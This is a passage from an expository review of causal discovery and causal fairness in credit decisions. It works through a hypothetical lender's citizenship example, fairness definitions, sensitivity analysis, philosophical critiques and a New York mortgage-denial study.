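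The graph that engineers had derived from the dependencies between services in a cloud application beat the shuffled graphs in every scenario, but when traffic was high, the outlier tests rejected it for almost all the anomalies examined. On measurements of light from a laboratory device whose workings are well understood, the outlier tests rejected the accepted graph no more often than expected by chance.

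### Resampled records and smaller sets of columns

A graph learned by an algorithm may depend on which applicants happened to be in the file. The standard check is to draw new files of the same size from the records, with repeats allowed, learn a graph from each, and count how often each arrow appears. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* gives the cut-off for its mortgage graph, 60 appearances in 100 files, but not the count for each arrow, so a reader can't tell an arrow that appeared every time from one that barely met the cut-off. A count of 60 in 100 files is consistent with a true rate of about 50% to 70%.

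The 60% cut-off is also less strict than it looks. A link whose measured partial correlation is exactly at the test's threshold reappears in about half of the resampled files, because resampling raises the correlation as often as it lowers it. In the mortgage file, where the threshold is 0.027, a link would need a partial correlation of only about 0.030 to reappear 60% of the time if a single test decided whether to keep it.

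Resampling reveals only errors due to chance. The false link that the approval rule creates between two traits among approved applicants would appear in nearly every resampled file.

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) vary which columns the algorithm is given, rather than which rows. The algorithm learns one graph from all the variables and others from smaller sets, and the analyst looks for contradictions. In the case where unrecorded family wealth raises both income and history, two of the smaller sets give contradictory graphs. Given regional wages, income and history, PC finds regional wages and history independent and draws an arrow from history to income. Given income, history and student accounts, it finds income and student accounts independent and draws the arrow from income to history. Both results would be stable under resampling, but they can't both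 be right. The contradiction shows that one of PC's assumptions has failed, in this case the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

Faller and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated datasets with an algorithm that allows for hidden causes. The more often its graphs contradicted one another, the further its full graph tended to be from the true one. The partial correlation was 0.52, controlling for the number of arrows in the true graph. When they used the contradictions to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked a setting at least as good as the other for 72% of the datasets.

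An algorithm's graphs can agree across different sets of columns and still be wrong. An algorithm that always drew arrows from low variance to high variance would never reverse an arrow from one set to another, yet a change of units could reverse it. Agreement is also uninformative for the invented lender, because any two of its three attributes are correlated. PC therefore draws a line without an arrowhead between each pair, which leaves no directions that could conflict. Faller and colleagues also don't say how much agreement would be enough.

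### Three algorithms on income data

Another check is to run algorithms that rely on different assumptions. *Causal Humility* did this with PC, FCI and GES on Adult, a dataset on whether people earn more than $50,000, and traced the paths to salary from sex, race, age and marital status.

PC's graph has a direct arrow from sex to salary, along with several longer paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES's graph has far fewer arrows. It includes the direct one from sex to salary but no directed path from race to salary. In FCI's graph, only marital status has a path to salary on which every arrowhead is certain, and the effects of sex, race and age remain unresolved. The written comparison covers age only for FCI. No path to salary from sex, race, age or marital status is fully directed in all three graphs.

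The difference between PC and FCI is partly by design, since FCI allows for hidden common causes. The difference between PC and GES is more troubling, because the two should agree given enough records. Adult has 48,842 records, so the more likely explanation is that its mix of numbers and categories doesn't suit the tests and scores. *Causal Humility* concludes that an analyst may report finding no path from race under one method, but not that race has no effect.

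Zanna and Sano (2025) show in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* how much such differences affect the estimates. On the same dataset, they counted the paths to salary from sex, age and race and estimated the combined effect.

| Source of the graph | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.386 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
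| Language model, asked pair by pair | 3 | 401 | 0.389 |
| Language model, asked one variable at a time | 0 | 11 | 0.0001 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 1 | 0 | 0.008 |

An auditor could report a large effect or almost none, depending on which row of the table they used. Agreement between two rows isn't reassuring either, since PC gives nearly the same total through 33 paths as the pair-by-pair language model does through 404.

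A simple vote among algorithms won't settle such disagreements. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared three algorithms, PC, GES and SIMY, by how realistic the records generated from their graphs were. GES did best on a dataset called Bank and worst on one about students. Treating one algorithm's graph as the standard doesn't work either. In simulations, Orchard and colleagues rejected every graph that was not equivalent to the one an algorithm had learned, which eliminated almost all the graphs, including the true one.

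All of this concerns income, and comparable tests on credit data are hard to find. The mortgage study used a single search procedure, and the Shiga Bank study judged its arrows by business knowledge. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), which uses the 1,000 applicants in German Credit, took its graph from an earlier paper by Chiappa. It also had to derive gender from a column that mixes sex with marital status, so even if the graph passed a test, the result would partly reflect marital status.

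*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) comes closer, using partly simulated loan data. The arrow between education and income could point either way, and so could the arrow between loan amount and duration, which gave four equivalent graphs. The method looks for advice to applicants that works under all four or, in a looser version, under a set share of them. The same idea works for the invented lender. Suppose an applicant with a score of 40 needs 45. Depending on which way the arrow points, an extra year of history adds 2.5 points or 2, and an extra 100 euros a month adds 1 point or 2. Two more years would be enough under only one of the graphs. Two and a half more years, or 500 euros more a month, would be enough under both, so the lender can give that advice without knowing which way the arrow points.

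### How often algorithms recover a known graph

Researchers test the algorithms on data that already have a reference graph. German Credit has 20 attributes, about as many variables as several of the standard tests. The table below gives F1 scores.

| Test | Reference graph | PC | GES | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease in newborns (Zanna and Sano) | 20 variables, 25 arrows | 0.26 | 0.34 | NOTEARS: 0.36 |
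| Heart failure patients (Nagesh and colleagues), direction ignored | 13 variables, 27 links | 0.37 | 0.35 | ICA-LiNGAM: 0.50 |
| Simulated random graphs (*Less Greedy Equivalence Search*) | twice as many arrows as variables | 0.73–0.78 | – | a newer variant of GES: 0.86–0.90 |

On the newborn graph, GES drew 16 arrows, about 7 of them correct, and missed 18 that are in the true graph. Zanna and Sano's own method, which combines a language model with statistics, scored 0.53. But they chose its settings by trying 1,000 combinations and comparing the results with the true graph, which a lender could not do.

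*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithms on the records of 299 heart failure patients. They found between 6 and 10 of the 27 links in the reference graph and added between 1 and 4 that were not in it. The reference graph came from one specialist and the medical literature, and it contains loops, so some of the algorithms' apparent errors may be the specialist's. The choice of graph also changed the fairness estimates. The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% under the specialist's graph and +3.2% under the FCI algorithm's graph, though neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

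Scores are much better on the simulated graphs. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) used only 500 or 1,000 records for each, so the small number of records can't be the main reason for the poor results elsewhere. Simulated data have no wrong codes or computed ratios, and usually no hidden common causes. Recovering a whole graph without error still takes a lot of data. In *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025), a version of PC for tree-shaped graphs recovered a 20-variable graph exactly in 21% of simulations. With about 1.8 times as many records, it did so in 95%.

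Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that benchmarks are not neutral, because their designers decide which kinds of graph and noise count. In their tests with 50 variables and 1,000 records, FLOP, a search that uses the BIC, beat DirectLiNGAM on random graphs, although the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On simple chains, DirectLiNGAM beat FLOP. Fifty equivalent graphs fit such a chain, so FLOP found the lines but had to guess their directions. Loan attributes such as age, income, credit history and debt are mostly linked to one another, which leaves few missing lines from which to work out directions. A good average on random graphs is therefore a poor guide to how an algorithm will do on a loan file.

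It also matters how errors are counted. By the usual count, a missing arrow from citizenship to income and a reversed arrow between history and income are one error each. Kugler and colleagues also use a measure that counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph would lead an analyst to hold the wrong variables fixed. By this measure, the missing arrow causes no errors because the causal order is still right, while the reversed arrow causes two because the effects of history on income and of income on history both come out wrong. The second measure is more useful for a graph meant to support advice to applicants.

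### Real interventions

Faller and colleagues call a randomised trial the gold standard for judging a causal model. A small one would be enough for the invented lender. Suppose 100 non-nationals take part and a scheme adds three years to the histories of 50 of them, chosen at random. If history causes income, those 50 will end up earning 150 euros a month more on average than the others. If income causes history, the two groups should earn the same. Chance would seldom produce a difference of more than 80 euros, so a trial with 100 people could show the direction of an arrow when a million ordinary records cannot. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) found the same contrast in simulated physical scenes. Adding 1,800 or 3,600 records of interventions recovered the true graph, while adding the same number of observations left six arrows without a direction.

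A lender can randomise only what it controls. It can vary credit limits at random to test the arrows from the limit to spending, missed payments and later credit scores. It can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, which supplies some of the missing repayment records. Neither experiment tests an arrow from citizenship to income, and no lender can assign citizenship at random.

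Policy changes can alter attributes that a lender does not control. For example, recorded credit history changes for some people when the bureau begins to count accounts held abroad. These people are not a random sample. They have lived in another country, and their pay may be rising faster than other people's because they are learning the language. Comparing them with similar people whose records did not change is fair only if the two groups' incomes had moved together before the policy change.

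A result also applies only to the kind of change that took place. Adding foreign accounts to a credit file changes what employers and lenders can see, but it does not give the person more experience managing credit. If incomes rose afterwards, that would support an arrow from recorded credit history to income among newcomers, but it would not show that the arrow is equally strong for people born in the country or that any other arrow in the graph is right.

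## What must hold for a fairness claim

A fairness claim such as "citizenship does not unfairly affect approval" usually depends on several arrows in the graph, so evidence for one of them is not enough. It also depends on a judgement about which routes from citizenship to approval a lender may fairly rely on, which no experiment can supply.

### Counterfactual fairness

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the formal definition:

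P(Ŝ_{A←a}(U) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŝ_{A←a′}(U) = s | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŝ is the model's prediction, A the protected attribute, X the applicant's other attributes and U the noise terms. A←a′ means setting A to a′ by intervention. The equation must hold for every applicant, every score s and every alternative value a′.

The calculation has three steps. Take the non-national with 2 years of credit history and an income of 2,000 euros a month, whom the invented lender scored 34:

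1. Work out the applicant's noise terms. Non-nationals average 4 years of history, so the noise in history is −2. People with 2 years of history and no citizenship average an income of 21, so the noise in income is −1.
2. Set citizenship to 1.
3. Recalculate everything downstream with the same noise. History becomes 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 years, income 20 + 2 + 2.5 − 1 = 23.5, and the score 10 + 10 + 23.5 = 43.5.

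The score rises by 9.5 points, so the model isn't counterfactually fair, even though citizenship is not one of its inputs. If the lender approves scores of 45 or more, this applicant would be rejected either way, but the average non-national, who scores 40, would be approved if they were a national.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the protected attribute. The invented lender has no such variables, since citizenship affects both history and income. It could use the noise terms or subtract 9.5 points from nationals' scores, but both repairs require knowing each applicant's citizenship. Leaving out the protected attribute can therefore make fairness harder to achieve.

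The repair reduces accuracy somewhat. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 when the model used all the attributes and 0.894 when it left out race and sex. It was 0.918 for their counterfactually fair model based on noise terms and 0.929 for the one based on an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge.

Equal averages are not enough to support a fairness claim. A model could strongly favour half of a group because of the protected attribute and penalise the other half just as strongly, and the average effect would be zero.

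### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness counts every path from the protected attribute. A lender that considers some paths acceptable needs to measure them separately. Write S₁(M₀) for the score of someone who counts as a national on the direct arrow to the score, but whose mediators M have the values they would have had as a non-national. With E for the average, the effects that Chiappa and Isaac define are:

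- Direct effect = E[S₁(M₀)] − E[S₀(M₀)]
- Indirect effect = E[S₀(M₁)] − E[S₀(M₀)]
- Total effect = E[S₁(M₁)] − E[S₀(M₀)]

For the invented lender, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 9.5.

A path-specific effect generalises this. The attribute takes its new value along the chosen paths and keeps its old value along all the others. To measure every path that avoids income, the analyst gives non-nationals the histories they would have had as nationals and leaves their incomes alone:

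E[S(H₁, I₀)] − E[S(H₀, I₀)] = 2 × 3 = 6

The same idea gives a weaker version of counterfactual fairness, which only requires that a person's prediction stay the same if the protected attribute were changed only along the unacceptable paths. Chiappa and Isaac show how to build such a prediction by keeping the attributes that the protected attribute influences only along acceptable paths and correcting the others. Here the correction adds three years to each non-national's history.

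### The seven conditions

These formulas give the right answer only if all of the following hold:

1. The arrows are correct.
2. No hidden common causes distort the effects.
3. The records measure the mediators without bias.
4. Past approvals have not distorted the sample.
5. The equations have a suitable form.
6. The graph ends in the output of the model that the lender actually uses.
7. Someone can defend the choice of acceptable paths.

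### Correct arrows: 6 points or 2.5

Suppose the lender considers any path through income acceptable, because income helps people repay, and every other path unacceptable. The two sets of equations for its records then lead to different conclusions about fairness.

| Path from citizenship to the score | If history causes income | If income causes history |
|---|---|---|
| through history only | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 |
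| through income only | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3.5 × 1 = 3.5 |
| through both | 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 3.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Unfair part | 6 | 2.5 |

The unfair part is almost two thirds of the gap in one column and about a quarter in the other. Both graphs give the same total and fit the records equally well because they are equivalent.

The direction of causation also affects decisions. With a cut-off of 45, the lender approves 17% of non-nationals and 80% of nationals, a gap of 63 percentage points. Removing the unfair paths would raise the approval rate of non-nationals by 40 percentage points if history causes income, but by only 15 if income causes history. The average non-national, who scores 40, would rise to 46 and be approved in the first case, but would rise only to 42.5 and still be rejected in the second.

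Reversing the arrow doesn't change the verdict that the model fails plain counterfactual fairness, because both graphs give the applicant who scored 34 the same counterfactual history, income and score. *Causal Humility* recommends judging each claim separately as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, instead of grading the graph as a whole. For this arrow, the claim that citizenship is worth 9.5 points is stable, while the claim that most of the gap is unfair is assumption-sensitive.

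### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make citizenship look more influential than it is. Suppose richer parents are more likely both to have citizenship to pass on and to open accounts for their children. If wealth accounts for one of the three years between the groups, citizenship adds only two. The path through history alone then carries 4 points instead of 6, the total effect is 7, and the remaining 2.5 points of the gap are not an effect of citizenship.

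Researchers disagree about whether those 2.5 points matter for fairness. Chiappa and Isaac see no problem with paths that lead back into the protected attribute, like the one from education to religious belief in their hiring example. Kusner and colleagues would also let a model use a cause of the protected attribute, but they argue that such a cause should often be protected too. Their example is a mother's race, which helps determine her child's. In lending, the equivalent is the parents' citizenship, and an analyst who protects only the applicant's own citizenship would miss any disadvantage inherited through the parents' citizenship.

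Even a recorded common cause can be a problem if the protected attribute affects it. If history affects both income and the score, and citizenship affects history, the effect of citizenship through income generally can't be calculated from records without a further assumption, such as linear relations. Rajamanickam therefore uses interventional effects, which replace each person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw from a group's distribution. These effects require weaker assumptions, but they describe groups, so they can't settle an individual complaint.

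### Mediators measured without bias

A path is judged acceptable because of what its mediator represents, but the lender has only a record of the mediator, which may be inaccurate. Suppose the application form counts only pay from domestic employers and so misses 100 euros a month of the average non-national's income. One of the 9.5 points then comes from the form rather than from what people earn. The graph still counts that point as acceptable because it passes through income, so the analyst reports 6 unfair points when there are 7.

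Credit history has the same weakness when the bureau ignores foreign accounts. Chiappa and Isaac describe a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. It took prior arrests as an input, and arrests partly reflect where the police patrol.

Measurement errors also damage fairness checks that need no causal graph. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined common parity metrics, which compare approval or error rates between groups, for three kinds of classifier on 14 standard datasets. They found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the assessments.

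### A sample that past approvals have not distorted

Lenders often check fairness on the loans in their books, because only those have repayment records. But most non-nationals score below the cut-off, so the approved ones are an unusual group. At the invented lender, approved non-nationals score 47.8 on average and approved nationals score 51.3. This gap is 3.5 points, compared with 9.5 among all applicants, because the lender rejected most non-nationals, which is what the check should have detected. To support a claim about approval, the lender has to use data on everyone who applied.

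### A suitable form for the equations

When a model combines attributes, the size of an unfair effect can depend on which group the analyst starts from. Take again the model with a 12-point bonus for a long history combined with a high income, and suppose that typical nationals have both and typical non-nationals have neither. Giving a non-national a long history without the income adds nothing, so the unfair effect appears to be 0. Taking the long history away from a national lowers the score by 12 points. Both are legitimate path-specific effects, so analysts should state which one they used.

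Claims about individuals need more than this. Suppose that whatever lengthens a person's history relative to other non-nationals would shorten it relative to other nationals:

H = 4 + 3A + (1 − 2A) × noise

Normal noise is symmetric, so this equation produces the same records as the original one, and the same results in every possible experiment. But under this equation, the applicant who scored 34 would, as a national, have had a history of 7 + 2 = 9 years, an income of 25.5 and a score of 53.5, and would have been approved. Under the original equation, the same applicant would have scored 43.5 as a national and been rejected.

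The new equation is far-fetched, but no data can rule it out. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations in general cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures. A lender can therefore support a claim about the average effect of citizenship much better than a claim about what would have happened to a particular applicant.

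### A graph that ends in the model's output

Kusner and colleagues distinguish whether a client defaults from whether the lender grants the loan. A graph that ends in default, or in the decisions of past loan officers, does not describe the model now in use. If the lender doubled the weight on history, so that S = 10 + 4H + I, the unfair part would grow from 6 points to 12, even though the applicants and the arrows between their attributes stayed the same.

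How far to trust a simple test depends on this distinction. Yan and colleagues, who built Silva, write that causal fairness "could be indicated by a lack of paths" from sensitive attributes to the outcome. If the graph is correct and ends in the model's score, the test is sound, because citizenship cannot affect a score to which it has no directed path. But Silva learns its graph from the dataset, where the outcome is a recorded column rather than the model's score.

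Chiappa and Isaac have a counterexample from a music school, which is easy to turn into a lending case. Let M be how carefully a person handles money, which nobody records. Let A be 1 for nationals and −1 for others, with equal numbers of each. Carefulness alone determines repayment, but the recorded history also depends on citizenship, because the bureau ignores foreign accounts:

- Repayment: Y = M
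- Recorded history: X = A + M

No directed path leads from citizenship to repayment, and the two are independent. If M has a variance of 1, the best-fitting linear model of repayment that uses only history is Ŷ = X/2, or A/2 + M/2. Two equally careful applicants get predictions one point apart if only one of them is a national. A graph of the data would therefore pass Silva's test, even though the model trained on the same data would penalise every non-national. If the lender adds citizenship as an input, the best-fitting model becomes Ŷ = X − A, which equals M, so equally careful applicants get the same prediction.

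The test also depends on how the graph was made, since an algorithm may have missed a path. And it can class a model as unfair when most people would accept it, because it counts paths through acceptable mediators too. Yan and colleagues say that deciding whether a path is acceptable takes deeper investigation, and Silva leaves that decision to its users.

### Which paths are acceptable

The choice of acceptable paths changes the result as much as the arrows do.

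| Mediators whose paths the lender accepts | Unfair points if history causes income | Unfair points if income causes history |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| income | 6 | 2.5 |
| credit history | 2 | 3.5 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

A lender that accepts both mediators can declare its model perfectly fair without changing anything. The arrow's direction matters only in the two middle rows, where the lender accepts one mediator and rejects the other.

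The rule also has to cover paths that pass through both. In the table, a path is acceptable if at least one mediator on it is. A stricter rule would require every mediator on the path to be acceptable. Under that rule, with only income accepted, the unfair part would be 7.5 or 6 points instead of 6 or 2.5.

Chiappa and Isaac discuss university admissions in which women apply more often to departments with high rejection rates. One could consider the path through the choice of department fair because the university did not make that choice, or unfair if discouragement earlier in life shaped it. If the university lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred, the unfairness would lie in the arrow from department to admission.

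Income raises the same questions in lending. One reason to accept it is that people repay loans out of income, and a loan they can't afford harms them too. But part of the income gap may come from discrimination by employers, which the lender would then pass on. A lender might reasonably use income to decide how much someone can borrow but not how trustworthy they are. *Causal Humility* points out that better data may resolve uncertainty about an arrow but won't settle what counts as acceptable. The lender therefore has to give reasons for its choice, preferably before it sees which choice makes the model look fair.

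These requirements may explain why there are so few real applications to learn from. Rajamanickam cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024 in which no study had applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data. The review attributed this to the difficulty of specifying the causal graph.

### Sensitivity analysis for hidden causes

Lenders cannot record every common cause, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden one would have to be to change their conclusion.

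For the invented lender, suppose that income affects history and that family wealth may affect both. Let b be the true effect of an extra 100 euros a month on history, in years. Citizenship raises income by 3.5 and history by 3, so 3.5b of the three years come through income. The unfair part is then

2 × (3 − 3.5b) = 6 − 7b

If there is no hidden cause, b is 0.5 and the unfair part is 2.5 points. If wealth explains the whole link between income and history, b is 0 and the unfair part is 6 points. The unfair part would fall to zero if b were about 0.86, but that would require a hidden cause that raises income and shortens credit history strongly enough to give the two noise terms a correlation of −0.38. Such a cause is possible but hard to imagine. The lender could therefore say that at least 2.5 points are unfair, as long as any hidden cause moves history and income in the same direction.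 The same claim holds if history causes income, because the unfair part is then 6 points however much of the link comes from wealth. A hidden cause that also influences citizenship would need its own analysis.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, give a general version that does not assume straight lines. They allow for hidden causes that link the protected attribute to the outcome, to the mediators or to recorded background variables. A number Γ limits their strength. It restricts how much the distribution of the hidden cause among people who have the attribute may differ from its distribution if an intervention had given them the attribute:

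1 / [(1 − Γ)p + Γ] ≤ P(U = u | z, a) / P(U = u | z, do(a)) ≤ 1 / [(1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ]

Here p is the share of people with attribute a among those with the same background z. When Γ is 1, the ratio must equal 1 and there is no hidden common cause. When Γ is 2 and p is one half, the ratio may lie anywhere between 2/3 and 4/3.

For each Γ, the method returns upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious effect is the part of a gap that doesn't come from the attribute itself. Schröder and colleagues also train models to keep the worst case within a chosen limit, and illustrate this with predictions of prison sentences. The resulting claims are conditional, such as "the direct effect stays below 2 points unless Γ exceeds 1.5".

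Someone still has to decide how large Γ could be. Schröder and colleagues suggest basing this on expert knowledge or estimates from the data. A lender could, for example, leave out a recorded variable such as age, measure how strong a hidden cause it becomes, and ask whether family wealth is likely to be stronger.

In an example from *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), sex is the protected attribute and its direct arrow to the outcome is forbidden. The estimated harm along that arrow is 0.204. The lower bound never falls below 0.172 over the whole range of hidden-cause strengths considered, so the finding of harm is robust within that range. A finding of no harm would be harder to defend in this way, because a hidden cause could be concealing discrimination and the upper bound would also have to stay low.

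In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) applies the approach to counterfactual fairness. For models with nonlinear relations and additive noise, he computes the largest possible difference between two predictors built to be counterfactually fair, one of them biased by hidden common causes. If the difference is large, a prediction certified as fair under one set of assumptions could be far from fair under another.

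### Guarantees when only part of the graph is known

If the data leave the direction of some arrows unsettled, a fairness audit can report how much its result varies. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) resample the records many times, learn graphs from the samples, and repeat the audit on each graph. They measure how much the graphs differ on the protected attribute and everything downstream of it, and give a margin of error for how often decisions would change if the attribute were different.

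Resampling can't distinguish between equivalent graphs, so the margin may be too narrow. For the invented lender, the audit could report a figure close to 6 points every time and never 2.5. The analyst should add the equivalent graphs by hand.

Another option is to build a model that is fair whichever graph is true. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) starts from the rule that a model is fair if it uses nothing downstream of the protected attribute. For the invented lender, history and income are downstream of citizenship in both graphs, so the rule leaves the model with no inputs.

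Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, uses a standard that allows for acceptable attributes, which he calls admissible. Interventional fairness requires predictions to have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives the protected attribute, with the admissible attributes held fixed:

P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) = P(Ŷ | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x))

Unlike counterfactual fairness, this concerns groups and requires no guesses about individuals' noise terms. Chikahara's method works as follows:

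1. The analyst sorts the attributes into clusters, such as all the variables about employment.
2. An algorithm learns a graph over the clusters, which takes far fewer independence tests than a graph over single attributes. Some lines may stay undirected.
3. The method lists sets of clusters to adjust for, so that at least one set is right whichever way the undirected lines point.
4. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the unfairness, measured with whichever set gives the worst result. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

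He tested it on German Credit and other datasets. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model separates good borrowers from bad, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Unfairness is a distance between the groups' predicted outcomes, so 0 is ideal.

| Method, on German Credit | AUC | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes, no fairness constraint | 0.762 | 0.173 |
| Sensitive attributes left out | 0.695 | 0.101 |
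| Earlier method, graph over single attributes | 0.756 | 0.082 |
| Chikahara's method | 0.760 | 0.065 |
| Only attributes not downstream of the sensitive ones | 0.582 | 0 |

Chikahara's method removes more than 60% of the unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy. It is also fairer and more accurate than leaving out the sensitive attributes. Its lead in AUC over the earlier method is too small to mean much, since its AUC varied by about 0.06 between runs. The difference in unfairness, 0.017, is about twice the 0.008 by which its unfairness varied between runs. Under the strictest rule, shown in the bottom row, the model is perfectly fair but not much better than guessing.

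Nobody knows the true graph for German Credit, so Chikahara measured unfairness in these results with a graph from earlier studies. If that graph is wrong, the unfairness figures are wrong too. In simulations, where he knew the true equations, his method again did better on average than the other practical methods. With 45 variables and linear equations, unfairness was 0.081 without a constraint and 0.020 with his method, while the typical prediction error rose from 0.554 to 0.669.

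The method also assumes no hidden common causes, no loops among the clusters, and that independences between clusters come from missing arrows rather than effects that cancel out. Chikahara found that the method still worked fairly well when clusters formed loops. Family wealth would violate the first assumption in almost any loan file, so a lender would also need a sensitivity analysis.

Making a model fair under every possible graph can also mean giving up an input because one arrow can't be settled. If income is admissible, a model for the invented lender must have no unfair effect through history, whether citizenship adds 3 years or 1.25 years to history by paths that bypass income. No single correction for citizenship can cancel both effects, so the only linear models that are fair under both graphs ignore history, one of the lender's two inputs.

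### Can anyone intervene on race, sex or citizenship?

All these definitions involve setting a protected attribute to another value. Some philosophers and social scientists deny that this makes sense for race or sex. If they are right, their objection applies even to a graph built from perfect data.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow in a graph and leave the rest as they are. Path-specific effects depend on this assumption. Their first example is a graph with one arrow from being Catholic to believing in papal infallibility and another to attending Sunday Mass. Modularity implies that if every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have all its other effects. But those beliefs and practices partly constitute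 Catholicism, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule, so they are not effects of it.

They think the same is true of sex. In graphs of university admissions, an arrow runs from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a bodily trait that existed first and then led people towards or away from mathematics. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society and one reason sex discrimination is wrong. An analyst who removes that path and measures what remains is no longer studying sex as a social status. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a category, as a basis for arguing about which practices wrong the people in it.

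Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what would have to be different for it to be true that Nora, a fictional mortgage applicant, would have got the loan "if she had not been Latina". If race does not exist, there is nothing to change. If it is a product of history and power, changing it for one person while keeping everything else about her the same may be incoherent. The counterfactual calculation best fits the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They ask developers to state which conception of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, and what gets lost when a social category becomes a variable, but they don't call for a ban on counterfactuals.

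Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. Experiments that change the names on job applications, for example, intervene on one aspect of race, how it is perceived. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this only moves the problem, because perceiving race depends on a conception of what race is, and people don't agree on one.

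Rahmattalabi (2022) extends the perception approach in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, a summary of a paper written with Alice Xiang. The analyst should specify who perceives the attribute, when, and from what. An experiment with names measures discrimination triggered by names, and one with postcodes might give a different result. Different people are also responsible for earlier and later stages of a process.

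For the invented lender, this divides the 9.5 points among parties who could have acted differently. Assume that history causes income, that the arrow from citizenship to history comes from how banks treated people when they opened accounts, and that the arrow from citizenship to income comes from how employers treated them. Changing the citizenship that the lender perceives at the time of application has no effect, because its model does not take citizenship as an input. Changing what employers perceived would make a difference of 2 points, and changing what banks perceived would make a difference of 7.5.

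The perception approach answers the objection best where a specific practice does the harm. A credit bureau can start counting foreign accounts without changing anything else about citizenship, so modularity is plausible for that arrow. It is much less plausible for the right to work without a permit, which is part of what citizenship is. An arrow from citizenship to that right would represent a definition, much as the arrow from income to the debt-to-income ratio represents arithmetic. An analyst who calculated the effect of citizenship with the right to work held equal would be comparing non-nationals with people who had been given part of that status. A lender can therefore better defend a claim about a named practice, such as "the bureau's rule on foreign accounts lowers the average non-national's score by 6 points", than a claim about the effect of citizenship as a whole.

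## Fairness findings on lending data

Nobody can verify all seven conditions on a real loan file, so readers of a fairness finding need to know which arrow or assumption, if wrong, would overturn it. The studies below cover American mortgages, two public credit datasets and a set of simulated applicants.

### Race and mortgage denials in New York

American lenders have to report mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Rajamanickam analysed 89,465 of these reports, all for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white ones. Rajamanickam wanted to find how much of this gap would remain if the two groups had the same finances, and based the causal graph on background knowledge and fair-lending practice, without using a discovery algorithm.

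Estimating natural direct and indirect effects requires that no hidden cause, such as inherited wealth, influence both finances and the decision. Rajamanickam considers this unrealistic and estimates interventional effects instead:

- Direct effect = E[Y(1, M₀)] − E[Y(0, M₀)]
- Indirect effect = E[Y(1, M₁)] − E[Y(1, M₀)]

Y(1, m) is 1 if the lender would deny a Black applicant with finances m, and Y(0, m) is defined the same way for a white applicant. M₁ and M₀ are random draws from the finances of Black and white applicants, respectively, in similar neighbourhoods.

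| Part of the gap | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | – |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | – |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | – |
| – through income | 1.4 | – |
| – through loan-to-value ratio | 0.7 | – |

These estimates come from a sample of 30,000 applications and adjust for neighbourhood, so their total does not exactly match the raw gap of 7.5 points. Rajamanickam concludes that ending direct discrimination would leave about three quarters of the gap. SHAP, applied to a model trained on the same data, attributed only 0.8 points to race.

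Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment, which American lending law forbids outright, and the indirect effect with disparate impact, which a lender can defend by showing business necessity.

But the split depends on the assumption that Rajamanickam set out to avoid. The proof assumes that the denial rate among applicants who have certain finances equals the rate that would result from giving everyone those finances. The two rates differ if a hidden cause influences both finances and denials.

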